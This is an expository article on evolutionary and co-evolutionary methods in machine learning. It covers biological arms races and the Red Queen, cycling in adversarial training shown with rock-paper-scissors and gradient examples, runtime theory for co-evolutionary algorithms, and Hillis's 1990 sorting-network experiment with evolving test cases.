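# Evolution and co-evolution as models for machine learning training

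## What is borrowed from biology, and what makes an objective adversarial

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods for finding good solutions by imitating natural selection. A program keeps many candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with changes, and repeats this, often for thousands of rounds. In co-evolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also changing, much as the speed a gazelle needs depends on the cheetahs that hunt it. The basic method goes back at least to the early 1960s. Serious interest in co-evolution came later, in the early 1990s according to *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on the subject. Engineers have since applied one or the other to image generators, game-playing agents and language models, usually alongside more conventional training.

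### The evolutionary loop

A candidate can be anything a computer can store and score, such as a list of numbers, a program, or the weights of a neural network. The candidates together form the population. Each has a score, called its fitness, and selection keeps or copies the fitter candidates more often than the rest. Mutation makes small random changes to the copies. Recombination, also called crossover, makes a new candidate from parts of two or more existing ones. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, repeatedly applied these steps to procedures for sorting numbers. Recombination joined the first part of one procedure to the last part of another, and selection discarded the worse-scoring half of the population in every generation.

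*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides one generation into three steps. The algorithm picks parents $M_t$ from the population $P_t$ by fitness, varies them to make offspring $Q_t$, and picks the next population $P_{t+1}$ by fitness from $P_t$ and $Q_t$ together. Parents therefore compete with their offspring for places, and a strong candidate can outlast a poor batch of offspring. Hillis instead replaced parents with their offspring. Deliberately keeping the best old candidates is called elitism. It is safe when the scoring never changes but riskier under co-evolution, because an old candidate may have earned its score against opponents that no longer exist.

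Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which keeps a single candidate, the network's current weights. Each step computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error on some training examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it also works on a program, a written prompt, or a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. However, a score carries much less information than a gradient. For a network with a billion weights, one gradient gives a billion numbers about which way to move, while one fitness evaluation gives a single number for how good a candidate was.

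Gradient descent and evolutionary search both use what they have found so far to decide where to look next, and both can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though better ones exist further away. A designer can also combine the two methods by training each member of a population with gradient descent and applying selection between the members.

Four ideas from biology, with different sources and purposes, recur in work of this kind: the arms race between hosts and parasites, population diversity, recombination and spatial separation.

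### Arms races and the Red Queen

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within groups as different as ammonites and mammals, old lineages in the fossil record seemed no safer from extinction than young ones. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes this pattern as exponential decay, where $N_0e^{-\lambda t}$ of $N_0$ lineages remain after time $t$ and the extinction rate $\lambda$ does not depend on their age. The pattern is puzzling because lineages should become safer with age if natural selection keeps improving them. Van Valen's explanation was that much of what a species must adapt to is other species, which are adapting too. A gain for one is a loss for its neighbours, which change in response, so all of them keep evolving and none gets ahead for long. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character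 in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run flat out just to stay in place.

Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, describe the extinction law as controversial, but they keep its underlying idea that conflict between living things can drive evolution even when climate and terrain stay the same. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, are more sceptical. In their simple game with three species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. This matters less to a designer of algorithms than to a biologist, because a programmer can set up a sustained contest and control how much pressure each side puts on the other, even if such contests are rare in nature.

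The mechanics of such a duel come from *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979). An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey. The prey evolves a counter-adaptation, which changes the pressure on the predator, and the result may be runaway escalation. The prey risks its life and the predator only a meal, so selection is stronger on the prey, which may out-evolve the predator. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. In their account, a race can end with one lineage driving the other extinct, with one reaching an optimum and so keeping the other from reaching its own, or with both settling at a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. A race may also cycle without reaching a stable end.

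In an algorithm, the hosts are the population of solutions, and the parasites are a population of tests or attacks that the algorithm rewards for defeating those solutions. A fixed set of tests stops separating good candidates from mediocre ones once nearly all of them pass, but tests that are themselves under selection can get harder as the solutions improve. Biology also suggests why designers use parasites rather than competitors as a model. Brockhurst and colleagues point out that competing species tend to diverge until they hardly affect each other, which weakens selection on both. A parasite cannot diverge from its host in this way because it depends on the host to survive.

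### Rare types, recombination and space

Selection reduces variety. Once one decent solution appears, its copies crowd out everything else, and a population of near-identical copies explores little more than a single candidate would. The biological argument for how variety survives comes largely from William Hamilton, who was trying to explain why so many organisms reproduce sexually. A sexual parent passes on its genes only half as efficiently as a parent that clones itself, so clones should take over.

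Hamilton (1980), in *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite*, attributed the missing advantage of sex to parasites, which live briefly and evolve faster than their hosts. Parasite strains adapted to the most common type of host find the most victims and multiply. That host type then suffers, while a rare type, which few parasites are adapted to, does well until it becomes common and suffers in turn. In such a model, a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When that dependence is strong enough, the frequencies of the types cycle, and in some of these cycles sexual hosts do better over the long run than any clone.

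*Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites* (Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese, 1990) later simulated this argument with 200 hosts, half of them sexual and half clonal at the start, and between two and twelve species of parasite. Each host carried a stretch of defence genes for every parasite species, and a parasite did better the more closely its own genes matched that stretch. The hosts that died each year were the 14 that parasites matched most closely overall. Although clones kept their full twofold advantage in reproduction, sexual hosts did better as the number of defence genes rose. In one set of runs, they nearly took over at every setting except a recombination rate of zero.

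Hamilton and colleagues use an analogy to illustrate why sexual reproduction helps hosts recover lost types. Each host type is a colony at its own point on the surface of a ball floating in water. The heaviest colony tips the ball over, goes under and dies, and then another side begins to sink. A drowned clone stays lost until mutation happens to recreate it. Sexual hosts elsewhere on the ball still carry the same genes in other combinations, so they can recreate the lost type by mating.

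Evidence from living hosts supports the idea that parasites favour sexual reproduction. In *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016) exposed the offspring of water fleas, which can reproduce sexually or clonally, to bacterial parasites collected from the same population a year later. Sexually produced offspring were twice as resistant as clonal ones. But Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, notes that parasites often select against sex in influential models where hosts encounter them at random. Parasites favour sex more strongly in Agrawal's own model, where offspring meet their mother's parasites slightly more often than they would by chance.

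*The maintenance of sex* describes an older argument for recombination, due to Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller, that does not involve parasites. If two useful mutations arise in different individuals, sex can bring them together quickly, while a clonal population has to acquire them one after the other. An algorithm might use recombination for either reason, to combine partial successes or to recover combinations that selection has eliminated. In both cases, the parts have to keep working in a new candidate. If a part depends on its old surroundings, splicing does more harm than good. Sex in nature has the same drawback, since it breaks up sets of genes that evolved to work together.

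Spatial separation slows the takeover by a single type. In nature, most creatures mate and catch diseases locally, so different types become common in different places, and parasites generally infect local hosts better than hosts from elsewhere. The algorithmic version is a spatial grid on which candidates compete and mate only with near neighbours. Hillis preferred it to random mating because the population could divide into local breeding groups. A good solution still spreads by migration between neighbourhoods, but slowly enough for different solutions to develop in other regions first.

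### Escalation and fluctuation

People use "arms race" loosely for any contest in which both sides keep changing. Brockhurst and colleagues separate processes that have very different results. In escalation the outcome turns on which side has more of something. Poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them are their example: selection favours more toxin in the newt and more resistance in the snake, and both traits climb. In fluctuation the outcome turns on whether parasite and host *match*. Parasites follow the common host type, rare types gain, and gene frequencies swing back and forth without anyone becoming better in general. (They add a "chase", in which the victim evolves away in any of several directions and the exploiter follows, as with pine cones and the bills of the crossbills that open them.)

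The same contest can shift from escalation to fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory population of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolving alongside a virus that infects it. For a long period, bacterial resistance and viral infectivity both rose. Then, as the drawbacks of resistance grew, both traits stopped rising, but the specific types on each side kept changing. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater disadvantage, the same pair fluctuated from the start.

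Someone training a network usually wants escalation, because it produces better candidates. Fluctuation produces variety, which helps in escaping a local optimum but may leave the best candidate no better than it was a thousand generations earlier. The two can be impossible to distinguish by win rate, because each side wins about half the time if both improve at the same rate, and may also do so if both keep cycling through the same strategies.

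### Fixed and adversarial objectives

A fixed objective scores a candidate against something that does not respond to it. Training a network to label a given collection of photographs with as few mistakes as possible is one. Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its correct label, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The goal is then to make the average loss small:

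$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

An adversarial, or minimax, objective has one learner minimise a quantity that another maximises. Training the same network to label photographs that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it is an example. Dong and colleagues give the standard formula, in which $\delta$ is the alteration and $\Delta$ the set of alterations that the rules allow:

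$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted alteration for each photograph, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this alteration does little damage. In practice nobody can search all of $\Delta$, so an attack procedure approximates the inner maximum. The network becomes robust to the attacks that this procedure finds, which may be fewer than the formula covers.

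With populations on both sides, each becomes part of the other's scoring. Dong and colleagues write the attackers' next generation as a function of the current attackers and the current defenders, and the defenders' next generation likewise:

$$A_{t+1}=U_A(A_t;\,D_t),\qquad D_{t+1}=U_D(D_t;\,A_t)$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_D$ are one round of selection and variation for the attackers and the defenders, respectively. A defender can fall in the rankings from one generation to the next without changing, because the attackers changed. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) treats this drift in what a score means as the central difficulty of co-evolutionary learning.

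Being evolutionary and being adversarial are separate properties. A population on a grid that evolves towards a fixed score is evolutionary but has no adversary. Two networks that train against each other by gradient descent, one producing fake images and the other detecting them, are adversarial without any population. Much confusion about what evolution contributes comes from systems that have both properties, because people don't separate the effects of the two.

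Two-sided selection can fail in ways that a fixed objective does not allow, and Cartlidge names four of them:

- Cycling is a return to earlier strategies, which happens when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- Disengagement sets in when one side wins every contest, so that scores no longer distinguish between candidates and selection has nothing to work on.
- Overspecialisation produces candidates that defeat their current opponents and break against others.
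- Stable mediocrity is an equilibrium in which neither side improves, although better candidates exist.

Cartlidge traces all four to relative scoring, and they have rough counterparts among the endings that Dawkins and Krebs listed a quarter of a century earlier. In biology these are outcomes rather than faults, because evolution has no external goal. A parasite and its host that circle for a million years have both persisted, and there is no external standard by which they have failed. A training procedure does have such a standard, because somebody wants numbers sorted or photographs labelled correctly. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguish a player's performance as measured against its current opponents from its performance on an external measure. For a game-playing agent, that external measure can be a held-out opponent, one that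 never takes part in training.

### When biology deserves the credit

An improvement on an external measure shows that a system works, but not that an idea borrowed from biology is the reason. To credit the idea, one has to know which mechanism the designers copied, since "inspired by evolution" can mean anything from full co-evolution to a random change followed by a test. One also has to know whether performance drops when they remove only that mechanism, an experiment called an ablation. Finally, one has to ask whether an explanation without biology would account for the result equally well.

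Hillis's two reasons why parasites helped show how hard that last question can be. First, parasites evolve to exploit whatever imperfect solution is popular, which keeps the hosts from settling on it. Second, only tests that expose flaws become common, so the computer wastes less time on tests that every host passes. The first reason is Hamilton's argument. The second does not depend on parasites, because any method of choosing difficult tests would save some of that time. Separating the two effects would require a run in which hosts face equally difficult tests that do not evolve in response to them.

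## Rock, paper, scissors: why two-sided selection can go round in circles

Rock, paper, scissors is the smallest game in which every strategy beats one rival and loses to another. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The player who picks the row then earns:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

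The game is zero-sum, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. An opponent can exploit any player who favours one strategy. The only safe plan is to pick each strategy a third of the time, which earns zero on average against anybody. When both players do this, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An ideal training procedure would end at this equilibrium, but selection does not, as a few lines of algebra show.

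### A population that never settles

Take a large population in which each member always plays the same strategy, and let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares that play rock, paper and scissors. A rock player who meets a random member beats the scissors players and loses to the paper players, so rock's average score is $s-p$. Likewise, paper scores $r-s$ and scissors $p-r$. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, each share grows at a rate equal to its own score minus the population's average score. Here that average is always zero, because every win is another member's loss. This leaves:

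$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(s-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(r-s),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=s(p-r)$$

Suppose half the population plays rock and a quarter each play paper and scissors. Paper spreads because it beats rock, the most common strategy. Rock then declines, scissors recovers by beating paper, and rock eventually returns by beating scissors.

The product $rps$ stays constant, because its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, which is $(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0$. The product is largest at the equal mixture, where it equals 1/27. In the example it starts at 1/32, so the population can never reach the equal mixture. The population also can't lose a type, because the product would then be zero. It travels round a closed curve with the equal mixture inside, rather than winding inwards.

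Over one full loop, however, each strategy's average share is exactly one third. Because $r$ returns to its starting value, its growth rate $s-p$ must average zero, so scissors and paper have the same average share. The same argument for $p$ shows that rock and scissors have the same average share. An observer who recorded only averages would conclude that the population had found the solution.

The cycling gets worse in algorithms, because they work in generations rather than continuous time. Suppose each generation multiplies each share by one plus its score. In the example, rock stays at 1/2, paper rises from 4/16 to 5/16 and scissors falls to 3/16, so the product of the three shares drops by about 6 per cent. It keeps dropping in later generations, because three unequal positive factors that average 1 multiply to less than 1, and the population spirals outwards. In a finite population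 one type eventually vanishes. If scissors vanishes first, paper takes over and the cycling ends, leaving a population that any new scissors player would beat.

When hosts and parasites form separate populations, each has its own shares of rock, paper and scissors and scores against the other's. In continuous time, the product of all six shares stays constant, although the product of either side's three shares does not. The two mixtures keep changing in response to each other, and neither settles.

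### The same loop in gradient training

Gradient training can circle without any population. Let $f(x,y)=xy$, where one learner sets $x$ and wants $f$ small while the other sets $y$ and wants it large. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and with respect to $y$ it is $x$. If both learners take a step of size $h$ at the same moment, a method called gradient descent-ascent, the update is:

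$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t$$

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by the factor $1+h^2$ at every step. With $h=0.1$ the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. A thousand steps of 0.01 add up to the same amount of training and increase the distance by about 5 per cent. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a circle. If the learners take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, the points stay on an ellipse and still do not converge on the solution.

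Each learner's step is an improvement against the opponent's current position, but the opponent moves too. So a training method that works well on a fixed objective can fail on an adversarial one, even when the code is correct.

### Selection as a learning rule

The resemblance between the two examples is more than an analogy. A widely used learning rule called multiplicative weights keeps a probability $x_i$ for each strategy $i$. After each round it raises the probabilities of strategies that scored well, where $v_i$ is the score of strategy $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate:

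$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{x_i(t)\,e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{\eta v_j}}$$

If $x_i$ is a share of a population instead of a probability, the same formula describes selection. In continuous time it becomes the replicator equation.

Chastain, Livnat, Papadimitriou and Vazirani (2014), in *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution*, extended the link to sexual populations. When selection is weak, the usual equations of population genetics take the form of a game in which each gene is a player that chooses among its variants by multiplicative weights. The genes all share one payoff, the organism's fitness, so this is a coordination game. The result supports the view of selection as a sound learning algorithm, but it doesn't cover opponents that also learn.

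Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied that case for a family of learning rules. A learner in this family adds up what each strategy would have earned so far, then plays the mixture with the highest total minus a penalty that discourages putting everything on one strategy. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a squared penalty gives a rule closer to gradient ascent. All of these rules keep regret low, where regret is the gap between what a player earned on average and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. In continuous time, regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, whatever the opponents do.

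Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that two such learners almost never settle down when they play each other in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof uses the fact that a player's scores depend on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own. As a result, a cloud of possible starting points can stretch and bend, but its volume never shrinks, so it cannot collapse onto the equilibrium. A second quantity stays constant along each path and keeps the path within bounds. (For multiplicative weights in rock, paper, scissors, that quantity is the logarithm of the product of the six shares, up to a constant factor.) Given these two facts, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 guarantees the return.

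The cycling persists if the two players use different penalties, and in networks where many players meet in pairs. If the equilibrium leaves some strategies unused, those die out and play cycles among the rest. But if the only equilibrium is a single best strategy for each side, both sides converge to it. An adversarial task with a clear best strategy therefore need not cycle. An example is a contest where each side names a number from a limited range and the larger number wins. The theorem covers finite games in continuous time, which excludes two neural networks trained in discrete steps. It gives a reason to watch for cycles in their training but doesn't prove that they will occur.

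### Averages and historical opponents

An obvious remedy is to use the average of the strategies visited, since it can be right while the current strategy is wrong. For $f(x,y)=xy$, starting at $x=1$, $y=0$, 100 steps of size 0.1 end 1.64 from the solution, but the average is only about 0.26 from it. After 1,000 steps, even the average is about 1.45 away, because the spiral widens faster than averaging can cancel it. Averaging is reliable only under extra conditions, and the usual regret guarantees for discrete steps require step sizes that shrink over time.

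In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of all the opponent's moves so far. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who replies only to the opponent's last move goes from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. In fictitious play, if the opponent has played ten rocks, five papers and five scissors, the best reply is paper, and one more scissors doesn't change that. As the game goes on, each new move changes the average less, and the players switch strategies less often. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that in every finite two-player zero-sum game the two players' averages approach a solution.

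In machine learning, developers can save earlier versions of an agent and keep training against them, as DeepMind did in its league for the video game StarCraft II. If a new version beats the latest opponent but becomes vulnerable to an older one, it loses points whenever it plays the older one. Extinct predators exert no selection on living prey, so training against past opponents is a fix to the biological model that takes little from biology.

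The guarantee applies to the average of a player's past moves, not to the latest move. In fictitious play, each player's latest move is normally a single strategy, and an opponent who knew it could beat it every time. Similarly, the last network from a long training run may be easy to exploit even when the mixture of saved networks is not. To benefit from the average, an engineer has to keep the saved networks and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' weights may not reproduce the mixture, because a network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights, and a network halfway between one that plays rock and one that plays paper might play anything.

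Robinson's theorem also assumes an exact best reply to the complete record, but a network trained for a limited time finds only an approximate reply to whichever old versions its designers saved. An archive contains only strategies the run has already produced. Some candidates evolved against an archive of past champions improved more steadily against their own ancestors but still lost to candidates evolved without an archive.

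### How long co-evolution takes

Cycling would do less harm if a population reliably passed a good solution on its way round. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, proved when this happens quickly for one algorithm, the pairwise dominance co-evolutionary algorithm, or PDCoEA. It keeps two populations, each of $\lambda$ strings of $n$ bits. A payoff function $g(x,y)$ scores a string $x$ from one population against a string $y$ from the other, and the $x$ side wants it high while the $y$ side wants it low. To make each new pair, the algorithm takes three steps:

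1. It draws two pairs at random, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$.
2. It keeps the first pair if that pair dominates the second, and otherwise keeps the second. To dominate, the first pair must pass two tests: $y_1$ is at least as tough an opponent for $x_1$ as $y_2$ is, and $x_1$ scores at least as well against $y_1$ as $x_2$ does.
3. It flips each bit of the chosen strings with probability $\chi/n$, so that $\chi$ bits of each string change on average.

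After $\lambda$ repetitions the new populations replace the old ones entirely, without elitism.

The test problem, Bilinear, depends only on the number of ones in each string. Write $X$ and $Y$ for those two numbers, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be constants between 0 and 1. Then:

$$g=XY-\alpha nX-\beta nY=(X-\beta n)(Y-\alpha n)-\alpha\beta n^2$$

The second form shows that this is the gradient example again, but with whole numbers and the solution at $X=\beta n$, $Y=\alpha n$. Dominance is cyclic around that point. Lehre shows that there are four pairs where each dominates the next and the last dominates the first.

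PDCoEA nevertheless comes close to the solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The proof requires a population of at least $2000\ln n$ on each side, which is about 9,200 for strings of 100 bits. The mutation rate $\chi$ must be a constant below about 0.012, so at most about one copy in 83 differs from its original. The proof also requires $\alpha$ to exceed 4/5 by at least the permitted error, and $\beta$ to be smaller than that error. Under these conditions, with high probability, the algorithm has to produce at most on the order of $\lambda^3n$ pairs. Lehre attributes these restrictions to the analysis rather than the algorithm, which in experiments found the exact solution for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ when suitably tuned.

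In the proof, the populations follow part of the familiar loop. Strings on both sides start with about half their bits set to one, and both sides lose ones until enough of the $x$ strings have fewer than $\beta n$ ones. Selection on the $y$ side then reverses, and its strings gain ones until they have about $\alpha n$. The theorem covers only the time until the populations first get there, so it doesn't show that they stay. Benford and Lehre have since addressed that question with a method for proving when a co-evolutionary algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium it has found.

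Lehre proved that if a problem's solutions are rare enough, PDCoEA almost certainly needs exponential time at any constant mutation rate $\chi$ above $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The algorithm selects even the best string fewer than two times per generation on average, and each copy escapes mutation with probability of about $e^{-\chi}$. Above $\ln 2$, a string therefore leaves fewer than one intact copy on average, so selection cannot preserve good strings. Neither theorem covers rates between 0.012 and 0.69.

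Later work moved to games with only two outcomes, where selection has less information to use. Lehre and Lin (2025), in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms*, studied a game called Diagonal, a simplified model of Hillis's sorting procedures and their test cases. A solution passes a test if it has at least as many ones as the test. The best solution and the hardest test both consist entirely of ones, so this is a game of escalation, with no cycle of strategies. Even so, algorithms that keep a single solution and a single test almost certainly need exponential time, although one of them solves some versions of Bilinear in polynomial time. The pass or fail result often stays the same when the solution or the test improves slightly, so the pair drifts at random.

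PDCoEA solves Diagonal in polynomial time if the mutation rate is low and the population is large enough. The proof assumes that every string starts with exactly half its bits set to one and that a constant fraction of the tests stays at the population's current level. In experiments with strings of 100 to 1,000 bits, Lehre and Lin got the best average times at a mutation rate of 0.3, and the algorithm became inefficient above 0.5. A large permanent population may not be essential. In *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024), they kept one pair but gave it many offspring in each generation, which was enough to approach the optimum at low mutation rates.

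These proofs concern simple problems on strings of bits, and PDCoEA can pair any solution with any test. *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm with Spatial Topology* (Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to spatially structured populations. Benford and Lehre studied combinatorial games, a class that includes Nim. They proved that an algorithm that evolves a probability for each bit, instead of a population of strings, finds an optimal strategy for one such game with high probability.

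### Measuring progress

The solutions to Bilinear and Diagonal are known, so we can check whether an algorithm has reached them. In most uses of co-evolution the solution is unknown, and we can't use the win rate against current opponents to check progress instead, because both sides keep changing. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) therefore proposed saving the best individual of every generation and playing each one against the opponents of earlier generations.

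Consider two runs of self-play. In one, each champion is stronger than the last. In the other, the champions play rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. In both runs every champion ties with its current opponent, a copy of itself. The seventh champion's results against the whole history separate the two:

| Opponent's generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating run | win | win | win | win | win | win | tie |
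| Cycling run | tie | loss | win | tie | loss | win | tie |

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a stricter version, the dominance tournament. The first champion enters a list, and a later champion joins only if it beats everyone already on the list. Each comparison is decided over 288 games. A champion that beats the fourth member but loses to the third stays out, so the list cannot contain a cycle. In experiments with programs that fight in the game Core War, researchers instead count the cycles directly.

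Both methods use only opponents from the run itself. A lineage can beat all its ancestors and still lose to a simple strategy that none of them tried. Held-out opponents can reveal this weakness. Because they don't change, they also allow comparisons between generations and between separate runs, as long as nobody uses the results to decide which candidates to keep.

Even a fixed set of opponents can mislead when strategies beat each other in a circle. Suppose the set contains six scissors players, two rock players and two paper players. A candidate that always plays rock averages 0.4 per game against them, while the equal mixture, which nobody can exploit, averages zero. The worse strategy scores higher because the set contains so many scissors players. A tester can guard against this by freezing the candidate and training a new opponent solely to beat it. The best such opponent averages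 1 per game against constant rock, 1/4 against a candidate that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, and zero against the equal mixture. For a neural network, no one can be sure of having found the best opponent, so a trained opponent's average score is only a lower bound on how exploitable the network is.

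## Sorting networks and evolving test cases: Hillis, 1990

Hillis used parasites in computing to work on a narrow, well-studied problem, which was to find the fewest comparisons that will sort 16 numbers. He worked at Thinking Machines Corporation, whose Connection Machine had 65,536 processors running in parallel. Evolution suits such a machine, which can score every candidate at the same time.

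### How a sorting network works

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each number travels along its own line, and each comparison joins two lines and swaps their numbers if the larger one is on the upper line. The list stays the same whatever the numbers are, so engineers can build it directly into a circuit. Cartlidge gives this example, in which five comparisons sort four numbers:

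| | Input | Compare 2 and 3 | Compare 1 and 4 | Compare 1 and 2 | Compare 3 and 4 | Compare 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Line 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Line 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Line 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The first two comparisons move the smaller number of each pair to the top half and the larger to the bottom half. The next two put the smallest number on line 1 and the largest on line 4, and the last one orders the middle two. Four comparisons could not sort every input, because four numbers can arrive in 24 orders, each needing its own pattern of swaps, and four comparisons allow only $2^4=16$ patterns.

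A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. If a network wrongly leaves a 7 above a 5, for example, it also fails on the list made by replacing every number greater than 5 with a 1 and every other number with a 0. Wherever two different digits meet, the network treats them as it treated the original numbers, and swapping two equal digits changes nothing, so it leaves a 1 above a 0. A computer can therefore test a 16-input network quickly, using $2^{16}=65{,}536$ lists of zeros and ones instead of the roughly 21 trillion orders in which 16 different numbers can arrive.

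The rule holds only if the network sorts all of those lists. Wolfram Science notes that allowing a network to fail on even one of them greatly reduces the number of comparisons it needs. A network can therefore sort all but one of the lists and still have far too few comparisons to sort every input, so the score is a poor guide near the end of a search.

The lowest known number of comparisons for sorting 16 inputs had been reduced several times before Hillis worked on the problem. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that needed 65 comparisons, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. Batcher reached 63 in 1964, as did Floyd and Knuth independently. Shapiro found a network with 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found one with 60.

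Green's network opens with 32 comparisons in four layers of eight. If the lines are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each layer compares the pairs of lines whose numbers differ only in one particular digit. Sergeev (2018) explains in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* that this opening puts the largest and smallest values in their places and partly orders the other 14. It reduces the 65,536 possible lists of zeros and ones to 168 different patterns, so the remaining 28 comparisons only have to sort those.

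### Breeding networks on a grid

Hillis searched among short lists of comparisons for those that sorted best, rather than trying to shorten working networks, because almost any change to a working network breaks it. A network's score was the percentage of test lists it sorted, which he could estimate from a random sample of lists.

Each network had two copies of its genes, as animals do. The genes were on 15 pairs of chromosomes, with four positions per pair and 60 in total. Each chromosome specified one comparison at each of its positions. The network included both comparisons if the two chromosomes differed at a position and only one if they matched, so it could have from 60 to 120 comparisons. Hillis wanted the longer networks as intermediate steps, because trimming a correct network may be easier than repairing a faulty one.

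Every network began with the 32 opening comparisons on both chromosomes and random comparisons in the other 28 positions. Two random choices rarely agree, so a typical network started with close to 88 comparisons. The population of 65,536 networks lived on a square grid whose opposite edges joined up, so that no network was at a border. Each generation had three steps:

1. The computer scored every network and removed the worse half.
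2. Each survivor produced sex cells with one copy of each chromosome. To make that copy, the program recombined the two chromosomes of each pair at a random point. Mutation then changed about one site in a thousand.
3. Networks mated with others close by on the grid, and their offspring took their places.

The score did not reward short networks, but they shrank anyway, which Hillis attributed to inheritance. A parent with a vital comparison on only one chromosome of a pair fails to pass it on about half the time, and some of its offspring then cannot sort. If both chromosomes carry the comparison, the parent always passes it on, and its network is shorter because the comparison appears only once.

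Hillis ran this procedure for up to 5,000 generations. Typically, one or a few equally good solutions appeared early, and their variants came to make up most of the population. When there were several, each took over a region of the grid, and crosses between regions produced networks that did not work. Progress then usually stopped. The best network had 65 comparisons, the same number as Bose and Nelson's method from 1962.

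### Test lists that evolve

Hillis then put a second population, the parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same grid point failed to sort. The network was now scored on the same lists, so each failure lowered its score and raised the parasite's. The parasites went through selection, mutation and recombination as the networks did.

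The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, fewer than Batcher's and Shapiro's networks and one more than Green's. Hillis reported that runs with parasites did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, whereas runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred.

Hillis credited parasites with attacking popular but flawed networks and with saving computation. To illustrate the saving, suppose one network fails on 1 list in 1,000 and another on 2 in 1,000. If each faces 20 random lists, the better network gets a perfect score about 98 per cent of the time and the worse one about 96 per cent, so selection barely favours the better one. A parasite made up mostly of lists that cause these rare failures separates the two immediately.

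Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and varying them across the grid, and those runs might have helped to separate the two benefits. However, he described only the evolving tests in detail because, he said, they gave the most interesting results.

The comparison between 65 and 61 is weaker than it looks. Hillis called the runs with parasites consistently better and faster, but didn't report the number of runs, the average or the spread. Each figure is the best result from an unknown number of runs, and more runs tend to produce a better best result. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticises the missing measurements and calls the paper's judgements "rather intuitive and loose". The runs with parasites could also go on for longer, but that probably matters less, since the others had stalled long before they ended.

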